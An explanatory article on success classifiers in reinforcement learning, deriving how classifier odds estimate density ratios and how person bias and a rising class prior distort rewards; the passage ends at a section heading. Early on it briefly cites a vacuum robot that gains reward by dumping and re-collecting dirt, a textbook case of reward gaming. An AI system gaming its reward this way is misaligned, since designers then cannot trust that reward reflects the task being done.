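# Success classifiers as density ratios when the agent generates its own unlabelled data

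## What is a success classifier, and where does its training data come from?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward on later attempts. In most textbook problems, a programmer writes a formula for the reward. A success classifier is a model that replaces this formula. A person supplies examples of the finished task, such as photographs of an open drawer, and the model is trained to distinguish them from the situations the agent gets into. The model's output becomes the reward. The person's examples stay the same throughout training, but the agent's data changes as the agent learns.

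### States, policies and episodes

A *state*, s, is a description of the world at one moment. For a robot it is often just a camera image. At every time step the agent receives the current state and picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the world changes to a new state. The *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of picking action a in state s. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until a step limit or some other condition ends it. The learning algorithm looks for a policy that earns a high average total reward per episode. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also describes an alternative to reward as feedback, imitation learning, in which an expert demonstrates the task and the agent learns from the discrepancy between its own behaviour and the expert's.

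Many algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which they draw training batches. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used one to train a real robot arm from camera images with one to four hours of practice per task. Algorithms without a buffer learn only from fresh data and typically need far more episodes.

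The density q_k(s) describes how often state s appears among all the states the agent visits in training round k, and can be read roughly as a relative frequency. Early in training, q_k puts nearly all its weight on images of a closed drawer with an arm moving in front of it. Later, open drawers become common. If the states come from a replay buffer, they include states visited under older policies, so q_k changes more slowly than the policy does. The *support* of q_k is the set of states with non-zero density.

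### Why people give examples of success

To write a reward formula for a robot with a camera, an engineer must first write a program that determines from sensor data whether the task is complete. Singh and colleagues list earlier systems that used thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to track the state of a door. A new task tends to need new equipment. A formula can also reward the wrong thing. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt, so it can earn more reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

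Demonstrations avoid the formula, but a person has to move the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely through the whole task. Singh and colleagues also object in principle that reinforcement learning was meant to let the robot find out for itself how to do the task, and a demonstration shows it how.

A *success example* is a state that a person has supplied as an instance of the finished task. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, describe such examples as answers to the question "What would the world look like if the task were solved?" The example doesn't show how to reach that state, and the person need not know how the agent could do so. If the task is to open a door, they may open it with two arms when the robot has one, or collect pictures of open doors from the internet. An imitation learner tries to resemble the expert throughout the task,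 whereas an agent with success examples tries to reach states that solve the task, by any path.

A set of examples can also cover several ways of succeeding. In one task, Singh and colleagues' robot had to put a book into any free slot on a shelf, and the 80 example images showed books in different slots. A single goal image would have required the robot to use one particular slot, wherever its arm started.

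The examples include no failures. A classifier trained only on images of open drawers can give every image the top score without making a mistake on its training data, so it also needs contrasting states. Fu and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a person should choose these in advance. Their method takes them from the agent.

### The training loop

The method is variational inverse control with events (VICE), and the rest of the analysis follows a loop modelled on it.

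1. A person supplies the success examples. Fu and colleagues used 500 states for a simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a spot three metres away, 1,000 for a maze, and 10,000 for an arm that pushed a cylinder to a target.
2. The agent runs its current policy and records where it goes.
3. The classifier trains on both collections, with label 1 for every success example and label 0 for every state from the agent. Its output D(s) lies between 0 and 1. Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, a penalty of −log D(s) on each example and −log(1−D(s)) on each of the agent's states. An output of 0.9 on a state from the agent costs 2.30; an output of 0.1 on the same state costs 0.11.
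4. The program turns the output into a reward, log D(s) − log(1−D(s)). This is the logarithm of the *odds*, D/(1−D). An output of 0.5 earns nothing, 0.9 earns about 2.2, and 0.1 earns about −2.2.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy so that actions which lead to high reward become more probable. Then the loop returns to step 2, and the new policy produces new states for the classifier.

Fu and colleagues' classifier scores a state together with an action, a complication that later work removed. It has the fixed form D = p_θ/(p_θ + π(a|s)), where p_θ is learned. The log-odds then equal log p_θ − log π(a|s), so the agent receives a bonus for actions that are improbable under its policy, which keeps its behaviour varied. Success examples such as a photograph of a book on a shelf don't include an action, so Singh and colleagues drew one from the current policy for each example. They took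 the agent's states from the replay buffer. For the questions about densities, a classifier that scores states alone, D(s), is enough.

The density of the success examples, p₊(s), depends on how the person collected them and on what that person means by success over a whole episode. VICE lets the user specify that the event should happen at every time step, at one given step, or at least once. The "at least once" option assumes that each example comes from the first step at which the event occurs. If the event is a drawer being open, the examples should therefore show a drawer that has just come open, not one that has been open for a minute, although both count as successes.

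VICE uses a *retrained* classifier, which the loop updates on the agent's newest states. With a *frozen* classifier, the programmer trains it before the agent starts learning and does not update it afterwards. Fu and colleagues built a frozen classifier for comparison, using success states and an equal number of states that a random policy had visited.

Robotics researchers now use both the classifier-based reward and its frozen form. *WoVR+* (2026) trains a small image classifier for each task, or for each stage of packing a phone, on pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and freezes it before reinforcement learning begins. *PAKT* (2026) has one classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module, and gives a reward of 1 when the output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Some models called success classifiers learn from data that a person has sorted. In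 *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it is complete. Images from those moments get label 1 and the others get label 0, so a person has judged the negatives.

Other recent work replaces the task-specific classifier with a large model that takes in both images and text. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) gives such a model 20 frames of each attempt and takes the majority of five outputs. With the reward model of *RoboReward* (2026), a robot arm's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% over 20 trials. These models need no success examples for the new task, but the retrained classifier still has the advantage that nobody has to collect or label failures.

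### Why the agent's states are unlabelled

The label 0 in step 3 records only that a state came from the agent. Treating it as "failure" does little harm at the start of training, because a random policy hardly ever opens a drawer. But Xu and Denil (2019) explain in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that as the policy improves, some of the agent's states are successes, and nobody has marked which. The classifier may then receive two nearly identical images of an open drawer, one from the person with label 1 and one from the agent with label 0. Xu and Denil conclude that the agent's states are *unlabelled data*, an unsorted mixture of successes and failures.

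They made this argument about imitation learning, where an expert's demonstrations take the place of success examples. The argument fits success examples better because a demonstration, unlike a set of success examples, includes early states in which the drawer is still closed. A classifier that scores single states would count some of these unsolved states as positives.

The success probability, ρ(s), is the probability that the task is solved, given that the world is in state s. For a clear image of the drawer it is close to 0 or 1. If the gripper hides half of the book, the image leaves the matter open and ρ(s) lies somewhere between. Averaged over the agent's states, it gives the *class prior*:

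η_k = ∫ ρ(s) q_k(s) ds,

the share of successes among the agent's states in round k. An agent that never succeeds has η_k = 0, and the label 0 is then correct for all its states.

The class prior η is the share of states that are successes, whereas robotics papers usually report the share of episodes that succeed. *SOLE-R1* (2026), for instance, counts an episode as a success if the condition holds at any time step, even if the robot lifts the object briefly and then drops it. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, and half of them succeed, but only in their last step. The success rate is 50%, but only 500 of the 100,000 states are successes, so η is 0.005. If the drawer were open for the last 40 steps of those 500 episodes, 20,000 states would be successes and η would be 0.2, at the same success rate. For episodes of T steps with success rate σ, η can be anywhere from σ/T to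 σ.

The class prior η also depends on when episodes stop. If successful episodes end at the moment of success, after 40 steps, while failures run to 100, the pool shrinks to 70,000 states, 500 of them successes, and η is about 0.007. An agent can therefore change its class prior by succeeding sooner, or by staying in the solved state, without succeeding more often.

The value of η used in a formula must therefore be measured in the unit the formula uses, whether episodes or states. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) describes η as the proportion of "the trajectory space" that corresponds to success and sets it to 0.5 throughout, but its loss averages over states. In the example where success comes only in the last step, 0.5 is the correct share of episodes but a hundred times the correct share of states.

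### Two samples from two sources

*Case-control sampling* is a study design from epidemiology. To learn what distinguishes people with a rare disease, a researcher recruits, say, 200 patients (the cases) and separately 200 people without the disease (the controls). Because the researcher chose to make half of the sample ill, the sample by itself cannot show how common the disease is, but it can still be used to compare the groups. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* (Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal, 2022) cites the well-known result for logistic regression, the simplest kind of probabilistic classifier, that with enough data the estimated coefficients and odds ratios are correct and only the constant term is wrong. The training loop has a similar design. The programmer decides how many success examples and how many of the agent's states go into a batch, and that proportion does not depend on η_k.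 But unlike the controls in the medical study, the agent's states are drawn from everything it did, including its successes, as if the researcher had recruited controls without testing them for the disease.

*Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning* deals with this kind of data, which has labelled positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives, but no labelled negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed. A patient whose record doesn't list diabetes may still have it.

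*Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) separates two sampling schemes, and a method made for one can give wrong answers in the other. In the single-sample scheme, some of the positives in one dataset are labelled, so the unlabelled remainder has a smaller share of positives than the population. If half the population is positive and nine in ten positives are labelled, only about 9% of the remainder is positive. In the case-control scheme, the labelled positives come from elsewhere, so the unlabelled set still has its full 50%. VICE's loop follows the case-control scheme, since the person's examples are not removed from the agent's pool.

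Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk also state that the class prior cannot be estimated from case-control data. Bekker and Davis say that estimating it from PU data requires additional assumptions. The two claims are compatible if the first means that the prior cannot be estimated from the data alone. The standard theory assumes that the population stays fixed while the learner trains, but here the agent produces the population, and both q_k and η_k change from round to round.

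The *density ratio*, r_k(s) = p₊(s)/q_k(s), measures how much more common a state is among the success examples than among the agent's states. The classifier's odds are an estimate of this ratio. If a certain view of the open drawer makes up 30% of the examples and 1% of the agent's states, its ratio is 30.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent's policy |
| p₊(s) | density of the success examples |
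| q_k(s) | density of the agent's states in training round k |
| r_k(s) | density ratio, p₊(s)/q_k(s) |
| D(s) | the classifier's output, between 0 and 1 |
| D(s)/(1−D(s)) | the odds |
| ρ(s) | success probability in state s |
| η_k | class prior: share of successes among the agent's states in round k |

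## What does the classifier's output measure?

The labels record only where a state came from, so a classifier that fits them well estimates the probability that the state came from the person. That probability is related to whether the state solves the task, but the relation depends on the person's habits, which the training data don't contain.

### The best possible classifier

Suppose every batch contains as many success examples as agent states. Averaged over many batches in round k, the cross-entropy is

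L(D) = −½ ∫ p₊(s) log D(s) ds − ½ ∫ q_k(s) log(1 − D(s)) ds.

Suppose also that the classifier is flexible enough to give each state any output, whatever it gives the others. One can then minimise L one state at a time. Without the factor ½, the penalty at state s is

−p₊(s) log D − q_k(s) log(1 − D).

Its derivative with respect to D is −p₊(s)/D + q_k(s)/(1 − D). Setting this to zero gives p₊(s)(1 − D) = q_k(s)D, and so

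D(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + q_k(s)).

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. Since 1 − D(s) has the same denominator, it cancels in the odds:

D(s)/(1 − D(s)) = p₊(s)/q_k(s) = r_k(s).

Counting leads to the same answer. The view of the open drawer makes up 30% of the examples and 1% of the agent's states. Among 1,000 examples and 1,000 agent states, it appears 310 times, 300 of them with label 1. The output that minimises the total loss over all 310 is 300/310, or about 0.97. The odds are therefore 30, and the reward, which is the logarithm of the odds, is 3.4.

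Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) use this result in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* to compare two sets of robot experience. They point out that training a classifier makes it unnecessary to estimate either density separately. This helps greatly with camera images, because a model of how probable a whole image is would be much harder to train than a model that tells two sets of images apart.

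The calculation also shows why leaving actions out does little harm. A classifier can score state-action pairs instead, with the current policy supplying the actions for the success examples, as in Singh and colleagues' work. Each pair then has density p₊(s)π(a|s) among the success examples. If the current policy also generated the agent's data, the pair has density q_k(s)π(a|s) in that data, so π(a|s) cancels and the ratio depends only on the state. With older experience from a replay buffer, the cancellation is only approximate.

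An output of 0.5 means that a state is equally common in both collections, not that it has an even chance of being a success. The ratio can't be a success probability, since it has no upper limit. Its average over the agent's states is ∫ q_k(s) r_k(s) ds = ∫ p₊(s) ds = 1, as long as the agent visits every kind of state among the examples, however rarely. The average of ρ(s) over the same states is η_k. The average ratio is therefore the same whether the agent has solved the task in 1% of its states or in 60% of them.

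All this describes an ideal classifier trained on unlimited data. A real network trained on a few hundred examples only approximates the ratio, but the problems below would remain even if the approximation were perfect.

### The mix of the training batches

Programmers don't always use balanced batches. If a share h of each batch consists of success examples, the weights h and 1 − h replace the two halves in L, and the same steps give

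D(s)/(1 − D(s)) = h/(1 − h) × r_k(s).

With one success example to nine agent states, h is 0.1 and the factor is 1/9. The densities have not changed, but the outputs have:

| Density ratio r_k(s) | Output, balanced batches | Output, one example to nine agent states |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

How much this matters depends on how the program turns the output into a reward. If the reward is the log-odds, the new mix subtracts log 9, about 2.2, from the reward of every state. When all episodes last 100 steps, every policy loses the same total, about 220, so the best policy doesn't change. When an episode can end early, each further step subtracts another 2.2, so the agent gains by ending episodes sooner. This incentive comes only from a setting in the code that assembles batches.

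A fixed cut-off is more sensitive to the batch mix. The PAKT assembly system's cut-off of 0.85 corresponds to odds of 5.7. In the loop described here, a state would need a density ratio above 5.7 to pass that cut-off with balanced batches, and above 51 with the one-to-nine mix.

Changing the weight of the success examples in the loss has the same effect as changing their number. In both cases the programmer chose the factor and so can divide it out. The other factors that separate the odds from the success probability are harder to remove, because nobody chose them and usually nobody recorded them.

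### From the density ratio to the success probability

Let p_U(s) be the distribution of all the states that a person visited while collecting the success examples, including failures. Eysenbach and colleagues, who introduce this distribution, note that the person may be quite bad at the task. If the examples are photographs from the internet, p_U describes the wider set of situations from which those photographs came.

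Let p_U(success) be the share of the person's states that are successes, the person's *base rate*. A success example is a state from p_U that turned out to be a success, so Bayes' rule gives its density:

p₊(s) = ρ(s) p_U(s) / p_U(success).

A state is common among the examples if it usually solves the task, or if the person was often in it. Dividing both sides by q_k(s) gives

r_k(s) = ρ(s) p_U(s) / (p_U(success) q_k(s)).

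The designer wants ρ(s), but the ratio equals ρ(s) multiplied by p_U(s)/q_k(s) and divided by the base rate. The factor p_U(s)/q_k(s) compares how often the person and the agent visit state s. Neither this factor nor the base rate measures how well s solves the task.

If q_k is the same distribution as p_U, the comparison of visits equals 1 everywhere and r_k(s) = ρ(s)/p_U(success). The ratio is then proportional to the success probability, and a state with twice the ratio is twice as likely to be a success. To get ρ(s) itself, one also needs the base rate. Suppose it is 0.2:

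| Success probability ρ(s) | Density ratio | Output, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The outputs in the last column rank the states correctly, but they are neither equal nor proportional to the success probabilities. A state where success is certain gets 0.83, and one with a 50% chance of success gets 0.71. Multiplying the ratio by 0.2 gives the success probabilities in the first column.

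One can also build this correction into training, as Eysenbach and colleagues do. They weight the positives by the base rate and the other data by 1, so that the odds equal a probability. Their classifier predicts success at a later time step, but the weighting works the same way for the current state. Because a probability can't exceed 1, an ideal classifier trained this way never outputs more than 0.5.

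Everything in the table depends on q_k matching p_U. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this as an assumption that the person and the agent have the same capabilities, and they say that earlier work, including that of Fu and Singh and their colleagues, makes the same assumption implicitly. The assumption is demanding, because a person who opens a drawer by hand and photographs it does not spend time in the same states as a robot arm that fumbles at the handle. Since p_U stays fixed while q_k changes in every round, an exact match in one round would not last.

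The formula makes two further assumptions. First, it uses one ρ(s) for both the person and the agent. This holds when the image shows whether the task is solved. But if the gripper hides half of the book, the same image may nearly always be a success when a careful person placed the book and nearly always a failure when an untrained robot did. Second, the formula treats the examples as a random sample of the person's successes. If the person keeps only sharp, well-lit photographs, those states become more common among the examples although they solve the task no better. This changes p₊ just as if the person had visited those states more often, so the selection can't be detected from the examples alone.

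### Two equally good shelves

Eysenbach and colleagues describe a cleaning task in which a person usually puts objects on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's data mostly involve shelves near the ground. A numerical example can show the size of the effect. Assume that both shelves are equally good, so ρ is the same for each, and that the person uses the high shelf 80% of the time and the agent uses it 20% of the time. Only states with the object on a shelf count, and the batches are balanced.

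| | High shelf | Low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Share of success examples, p₊ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the agent's states, q_k | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Density ratio, r_k | 4 | 0.25 |
| Output, D | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward, log-odds | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Two states that solve the task equally well have odds that differ by a factor of 16. Anyone who read the outputs as success probabilities would conclude that the low shelf is usually a failure. The robot gets more reward for the high shelf, which may also be much harder to reach.

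On a logarithmic scale, the person and the agent each contribute half of the distortion. If the agent used both shelves equally, the ratios would be 1.6 and 0.4, a fourfold difference due only to the person's preference. If the agent, like the person, used the high shelf 80% of the time, the ratio would be 1 for both shelves, which is the correct comparison.

States in which the agent has not put the object away don't affect the relative odds for the two shelves. If only a tenth of the agent's states show an object on a shelf, the high shelf makes up 2% of its states and the low shelf 8%. The ratios rise to 40 and 2.5, and the outputs rise to 0.98 and 0.71. Both outputs look like successes, but the odds still differ by a factor of 16.

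The problem would remain even if the agent's density were removed from the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues discuss DisCo RL, a method by Nasiriany that fits a density model to the success examples and rewards the agent for reaching states with high density. That reward depends on p₊(s), which contains p_U(s), so the agent would still learn to favour the high shelf because the person did.

### Why more data does not settle it

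The estimated share of the high shelf has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 success examples and 0.4 points with 10,000. Unlimited data would give p₊ and q_k exactly, and therefore r_k. It would not give ρ(s), which equals p₊(s) p_U(success)/p_U(s), because neither collection is a sample from p_U.

Three people can supply identical examples for different reasons. If the task counts as solved only when the object stays where it was put, a photograph doesn't show whether the task is solved, so ρ can lie between 0 and 1.

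| | Time spent on the high shelf | ρ, high shelf | ρ, low shelf | High shelf's share of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Ben | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Clara | 20% | 1 | 0.0625 | 80% |

Anna prefers the high shelf, and both shelves work. Ben has no preference, but objects fall off the low shelf four times out of five. Clara mostly uses the low shelf, where only one object in sixteen stays put. Each of them provides photographs, 80% of which show the high shelf. With the same agent, the classifier therefore receives the same data in all three cases and learns the same outputs, 0.8 for the high shelf and 0.2 for the low one. These outputs imply a sixteenfold difference in odds, which matches the difference in success rates for Clara because she uses the shelves in the same proportions as the agent. The true success rates differ fourfold for Ben and not at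 all for Anna.

The overall level of ρ is also ambiguous. If every ρ in the table were half as large, each person would need twice as many attempts to collect the same number of successes, but the photographs would look the same. Even when p_U and q_k match, the only constraint on the level is that no success probability can exceed 1. If the largest ratio is 5, the base rate is at most 0.2, but it could be 0.02.

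A larger network or better calibration doesn't help either. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the states it scores 0.8 have label 1. In the shelf example, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on its own batches, because 80% of the states with the object on the high shelf did come from the person. But label 1 means that a state came from the person, not that it is a success, so a calibrated output can still differ from the probability of success.

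Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that any method that learns from success examples must make an additional assumption about p_U. Their first option is to assume that p_U matches the data on the agent. Their second is to assume, for each policy, the p_U that makes it look least successful, and then look for the policy that does best under its own worst-case p_U. They prove that this is equivalent to minimizing the squared Hellinger distance between p₊ and the distribution of states the agent will visit. For two densities p and q, this distance is ∫ (√p − √q)² ds, which is zero when they are equal. In the shelf example, such an agent would ideally use the high shelf 80% of the time. Assuming the worst protects the agent against a wrong guess about the person, but the success probabilities stay unknown, and the agent's goal becomes to resemble the examples.

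### The same problem in epidemiology and ecology

Statisticians met a milder form of this problem in case-control studies. Write ρ(x) for the probability that someone with characteristics x has the disease, and η for the share of the population that has it. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person with characteristics x is a case:

[ρ(x)/(1 − ρ(x))] × [(1 − η)/η].

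The first bracket is the true odds of disease, and the second is the same for everybody. If 1% of the population is ill, the second bracket equals 99. In the sample, somebody with a 1% risk then has even odds of disease, or 50%, and somebody with a 10% risk has odds of 11 to 1, or 92%. Both percentages are far too high, but the second person's odds are 11 times the first person's in both the sample and the population.

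This is why only the constant term of a logistic regression, called the intercept, comes out wrong. The model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the intercept plus each characteristic multiplied by its coefficient, and sampling by disease adds log 99 to the intercept alone. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can estimate odds ratios from case-control data by fitting the ordinary model, as if they had followed a group of people forward in time. Anderson had proved a version in 1972 for characteristics that take separate values, such as smoker or non-smoker. Prentice and Pyke removed that restriction, as Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000) recount in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*. Breslow and colleagues also state that the original intercept is not identifiable,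 which means that many values of it fit the same data equally well, so a bigger study of the same design would not determine it.

Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to separate a robot's successful episodes from its failed ones, using an existing signal to label them. At a given time step, both sets come from the same pool of experience, so how often the robot visited a state is a factor in both densities and cancels in their ratio. The odds then depend on how often the stored episodes succeeded after passing through that state, and on one constant. A robot that visits one shelf more often than others would not distort this comparison. However, the method requires something that already detects success, which is the job a success classifier is supposed to do.

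A success classifier is trained without examples labelled as failures. *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls* (Imbens and Lancaster, 1993; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* as Lancaster and Imbens, 1996) analyses a situation closer to this one. A researcher compares a sample of, say, unemployed people with a random sample of the whole population from a source that did not record employment. The second sample is "contaminated" because it contains an unknown number of unemployed people.

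With contaminated controls and equal samples, the odds are ρ(x)/η. Dividing the odds for one kind of person by the odds for another cancels η, so the researcher can compare their probabilities, but can't say how high either probability is without knowing η. Ordinary case-control data give a ratio of odds instead of a ratio of probabilities, and the two ratios differ greatly when probabilities are high. For example, if two groups have unemployment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, their true odds are 1 and 9, so the ratio from an ordinary case-control study is 9. With contaminated controls, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

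For the same reason, the result about the intercept no longer holds. Imbens and Lancaster show that when the true model is logistic, the probability of belonging to the first sample is not logistic, so a researcher who fits an ordinary logistic regression gets the coefficients wrong too. They also point out that knowing the exact form of the model is generally enough to work out its parameters, including the overall level. For example, a logistic curve flattens out as ρ(x) approaches 1, so the height at which ρ(x)/η flattens out reveals η. This requires assuming the curve's shape, so it doesn't work with a neural network that can learn any shape.

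Imbens and Lancaster note that even when η is known, an estimate of ρ(x) made without assuming a shape for the function ρ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if η is 0.2 and sampling error raises the estimated ratio to 6, the estimated probability is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

Ecologists have the same kind of data when they map where a species lives. They have records of places where somebody saw it, but establishing that it is absent can be prohibitively expensive (Ward, Hastie and colleagues, 2009). The second sample therefore consists of locations from the full landscape, where the species' presence is unknown. In *Presence-Only Data and the EM Algorithm*, Ward and colleagues propose a way to estimate the underlying model of presence and absence from such data.

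In *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, another work on such data, a formula relates the classifier's output to the probability of presence. In the notation used here, with n₁ recorded presences and n₀ background locations, it is

D(x) = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n₁) × η/ρ(x)),

where η is the species' prevalence, the share of all locations where it lives. The odds are therefore (n₁/n₀) × ρ(x)/η, which combines the effect of the batch mix with that of the base rate. With 100 presences and 900 background locations, a forest where the species has an 80% chance of living gets an output of 0.31 if the prevalence is 20%. A forest with an 8% chance gets the same output if the prevalence is 2%. The data yield the relative probability of presence, such as "twice as likely here as there", and not the absolute probability. The same work calls an accurate advance estimate of the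 prevalence difficult to obtain in practice.

| Design | States or people with label 0 | Odds with equal samples | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case-control study | Sorted negatives | [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 − η)/η] | Odds |
| Contaminated controls, presence-only data | Unsorted sample of the population that the positives came from | ρ/η | Probabilities |
| Success classifier | Unsorted states of the agent | ρ p_U / (p_U(success) q_k) | Probabilities, only where p_U/q_k is constant |

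In the first two designs, both samples come from one population, so the frequency of each kind of person or place cancels. But a success classifier takes its positives from the person's population and its unlabelled data from the agent's. The ecological equivalent would be a survey where volunteers record birds mainly along roads, while the background locations come from the whole landscape. A classifier trained on these samples would give high outputs to roadsides even if the birds were equally common everywhere.

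## What happens to the output as the agent succeeds more often?

Suppose the person's success examples are distributed exactly like the agent's own successes. The classifier's output for a given state still changes during training, because the agent adds more successes to the pool labelled 0 as it improves.

### The class prior in the output

Among the agent's states, the successes have density ρ(s)q_k(s)/η_k, where the division by η_k makes the total equal 1. The assumption is therefore

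p₊(s) = ρ(s) q_k(s) / η_k.

Dividing both sides by q_k(s) gives the density ratio. With balanced batches, the output is r_k/(1 + r_k):

r_k(s) = ρ(s)/η_k,

D(s) = ρ(s) / (ρ(s) + η_k).

This is the formula for contaminated controls again, except that η_k now rises as the agent learns.

The assumption requires the person and the robot to succeed in the same ways, but they may fail in different ways, so p_U and q_k don't have to match fully. Although the examples never change, the assumption can hold in every round if the agent succeeds more often but still in the same ways.

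Since ρ(s) is at most 1, no state can score above 1/(1 + η_k). For example, if the classifier is trained on 1,000 success examples and 1,000 agent states, half of which are successes, then 1,500 of its images show the solved task, and 1,000 of those have label 1. Nothing in the images distinguishes the person's open drawers from the agent's, so the best output for all 1,500 is 1,000/1,500, or 0.667.

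The table gives the outputs at four stages of training. An example of a state with ρ below 1 is one in which the robot has put an object down near the edge of a shelf, where some objects stay and others fall.

| Class prior η_k | Output for ρ = 1 (the ceiling) | Output for ρ = 0.5 | Output for ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
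| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.357 | 0.053 |

Early in training, the output is barely higher for a state that always leads to success than for one that does so half the time. Even a state with a 5% chance of success scores 0.833. Late in training, the scores of these three states are further apart, but the state that always leads to success scores only 0.526. Outputs from different rounds are not comparable, because 0.833 can correspond to a 5% chance of success in one round and a 50% chance in another.

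### What a score above 0.5 means

The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when ρ(s) is greater than η_k, meaning the state is more likely to be a success than the agent's average state. For example, a state with a 2% chance of success scores 0.67 when η_k is 0.01, while a state with an 85% chance scores 0.49 when η_k is 0.9.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, train a large robot-control model, the student, to behave like a stronger one, the teacher. Their classifier compares recorded joint positions from the two, and the student gets a positive reward when the classifier's output is above 0.5. They describe this reward as measuring similarity to the teacher, not success at the task.

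A fixed cut-off above 0.5 eventually rejects every state as the agent improves. If a programmer applied the PAKT assembly system's cut-off of 0.85 (odds of 5.7) to a retrained classifier, no state could pass once η_k rose above 0.176, because even a certain success would have odds below 5.7. The agent would stop receiving any reward when it had just become moderately competent.

### Four rewards from the same output

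Programmers turn the classifier's output D into a reward in several ways. Fu and colleagues use the log-odds, as do Zhu and Wang. Xu and Denil use −log(1−D), the usual choice in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to separate an expert's behaviour from the agent's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses log D to score a language model's responses. D can also be the reward itself. Under the assumption above, each form is a simple function of ρ and η_k. Each cell in the table gives the reward when success is certain, followed by the reward for a state with ρ = 0.5.

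| η_k | D | log D | −log(1−D) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.98 | −0.01 / −0.02 | 4.62 / 3.93 | 4.61 / 3.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 / 0.83 | −0.10 / −0.18 | 2.40 / 1.79 | 2.30 / 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 / 0.50 | −0.41 / −0.69 | 1.10 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 / 0.36 | −0.64 / −1.03 | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.11 / −0.59 |

With log-odds as the reward, a certain success always earns log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than a half-success. The log-odds are the sum of log D and −log(1−D), so the 0.69 is split between those two terms. At η_k = 0.01, log D contributes only 0.01, so an agent that rarely succeeds gets almost no signal from log D that a certain success is better than a half-success. At η_k = 0.9, log D contributes 0.39 and −log(1−D) contributes 0.31.

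If D itself is the reward, the best policy can change with the class prior even when all episodes have the same length. Suppose policy A spends 80 of 100 steps in a state that certainly solves the task and 20 in a state that certainly doesn't, while policy B spends all 100 steps in a state with ρ = 0.5. A earns 79 and B earns 98 when η_k is 0.01, but A earns 42 and B earns 36 when η_k is 0.9. B therefore earns more than A early in training and less later, although A is in a solved state more often throughout.

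Log-odds avoid the switch. Substituting r_k = ρ/η_k gives

log-odds = log ρ(s) − log η_k,

so the class prior adds the same amount, −log η_k, to the reward of every state. Like the constant from the batch mix, it can't affect which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, a rule that Fu and colleagues state for any constant added to the reward. In Zhu and Wang's algorithm the constant drops out explicitly, because it subtracts the average total of a group of attempts at the same task from each attempt's total. The best policy for log-odds is still not necessarily the one with the most successes. It would choose B over A at every stage, because the logarithm of a zero success probability is minus infinity.

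In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) explain that each reward form corresponds to a different measure of distance between the expert's behaviour and the agent's. They also compare the form used by a method called FAIRL, −r log r, where r is the density ratio. This reward is highest at a ratio of about 0.37 and falls steeply above that. With η_k = 0.01, a certain success would receive a reward of −461 and a half-success −196. The form makes sense for spreading gradually over an expert's behaviour, but it does not work as a measure of success. Chirra and colleagues also had a language model write new reward formulas and kept those that trained policies closest to the expert. The resulting reward outperformed the established ones on simulated control tasks and small video games that the search had not used.

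Tsao and colleagues compared several increasing functions of the classifier's output as rewards on simulated kitchen tasks. All of them sped up learning compared with a reward for final success alone, and log-odds did so most consistently. However, the classifier's training data included reliably labelled failures, so the experiment doesn't show how well each function works when the class prior rises.

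### Where the constant stops being constant

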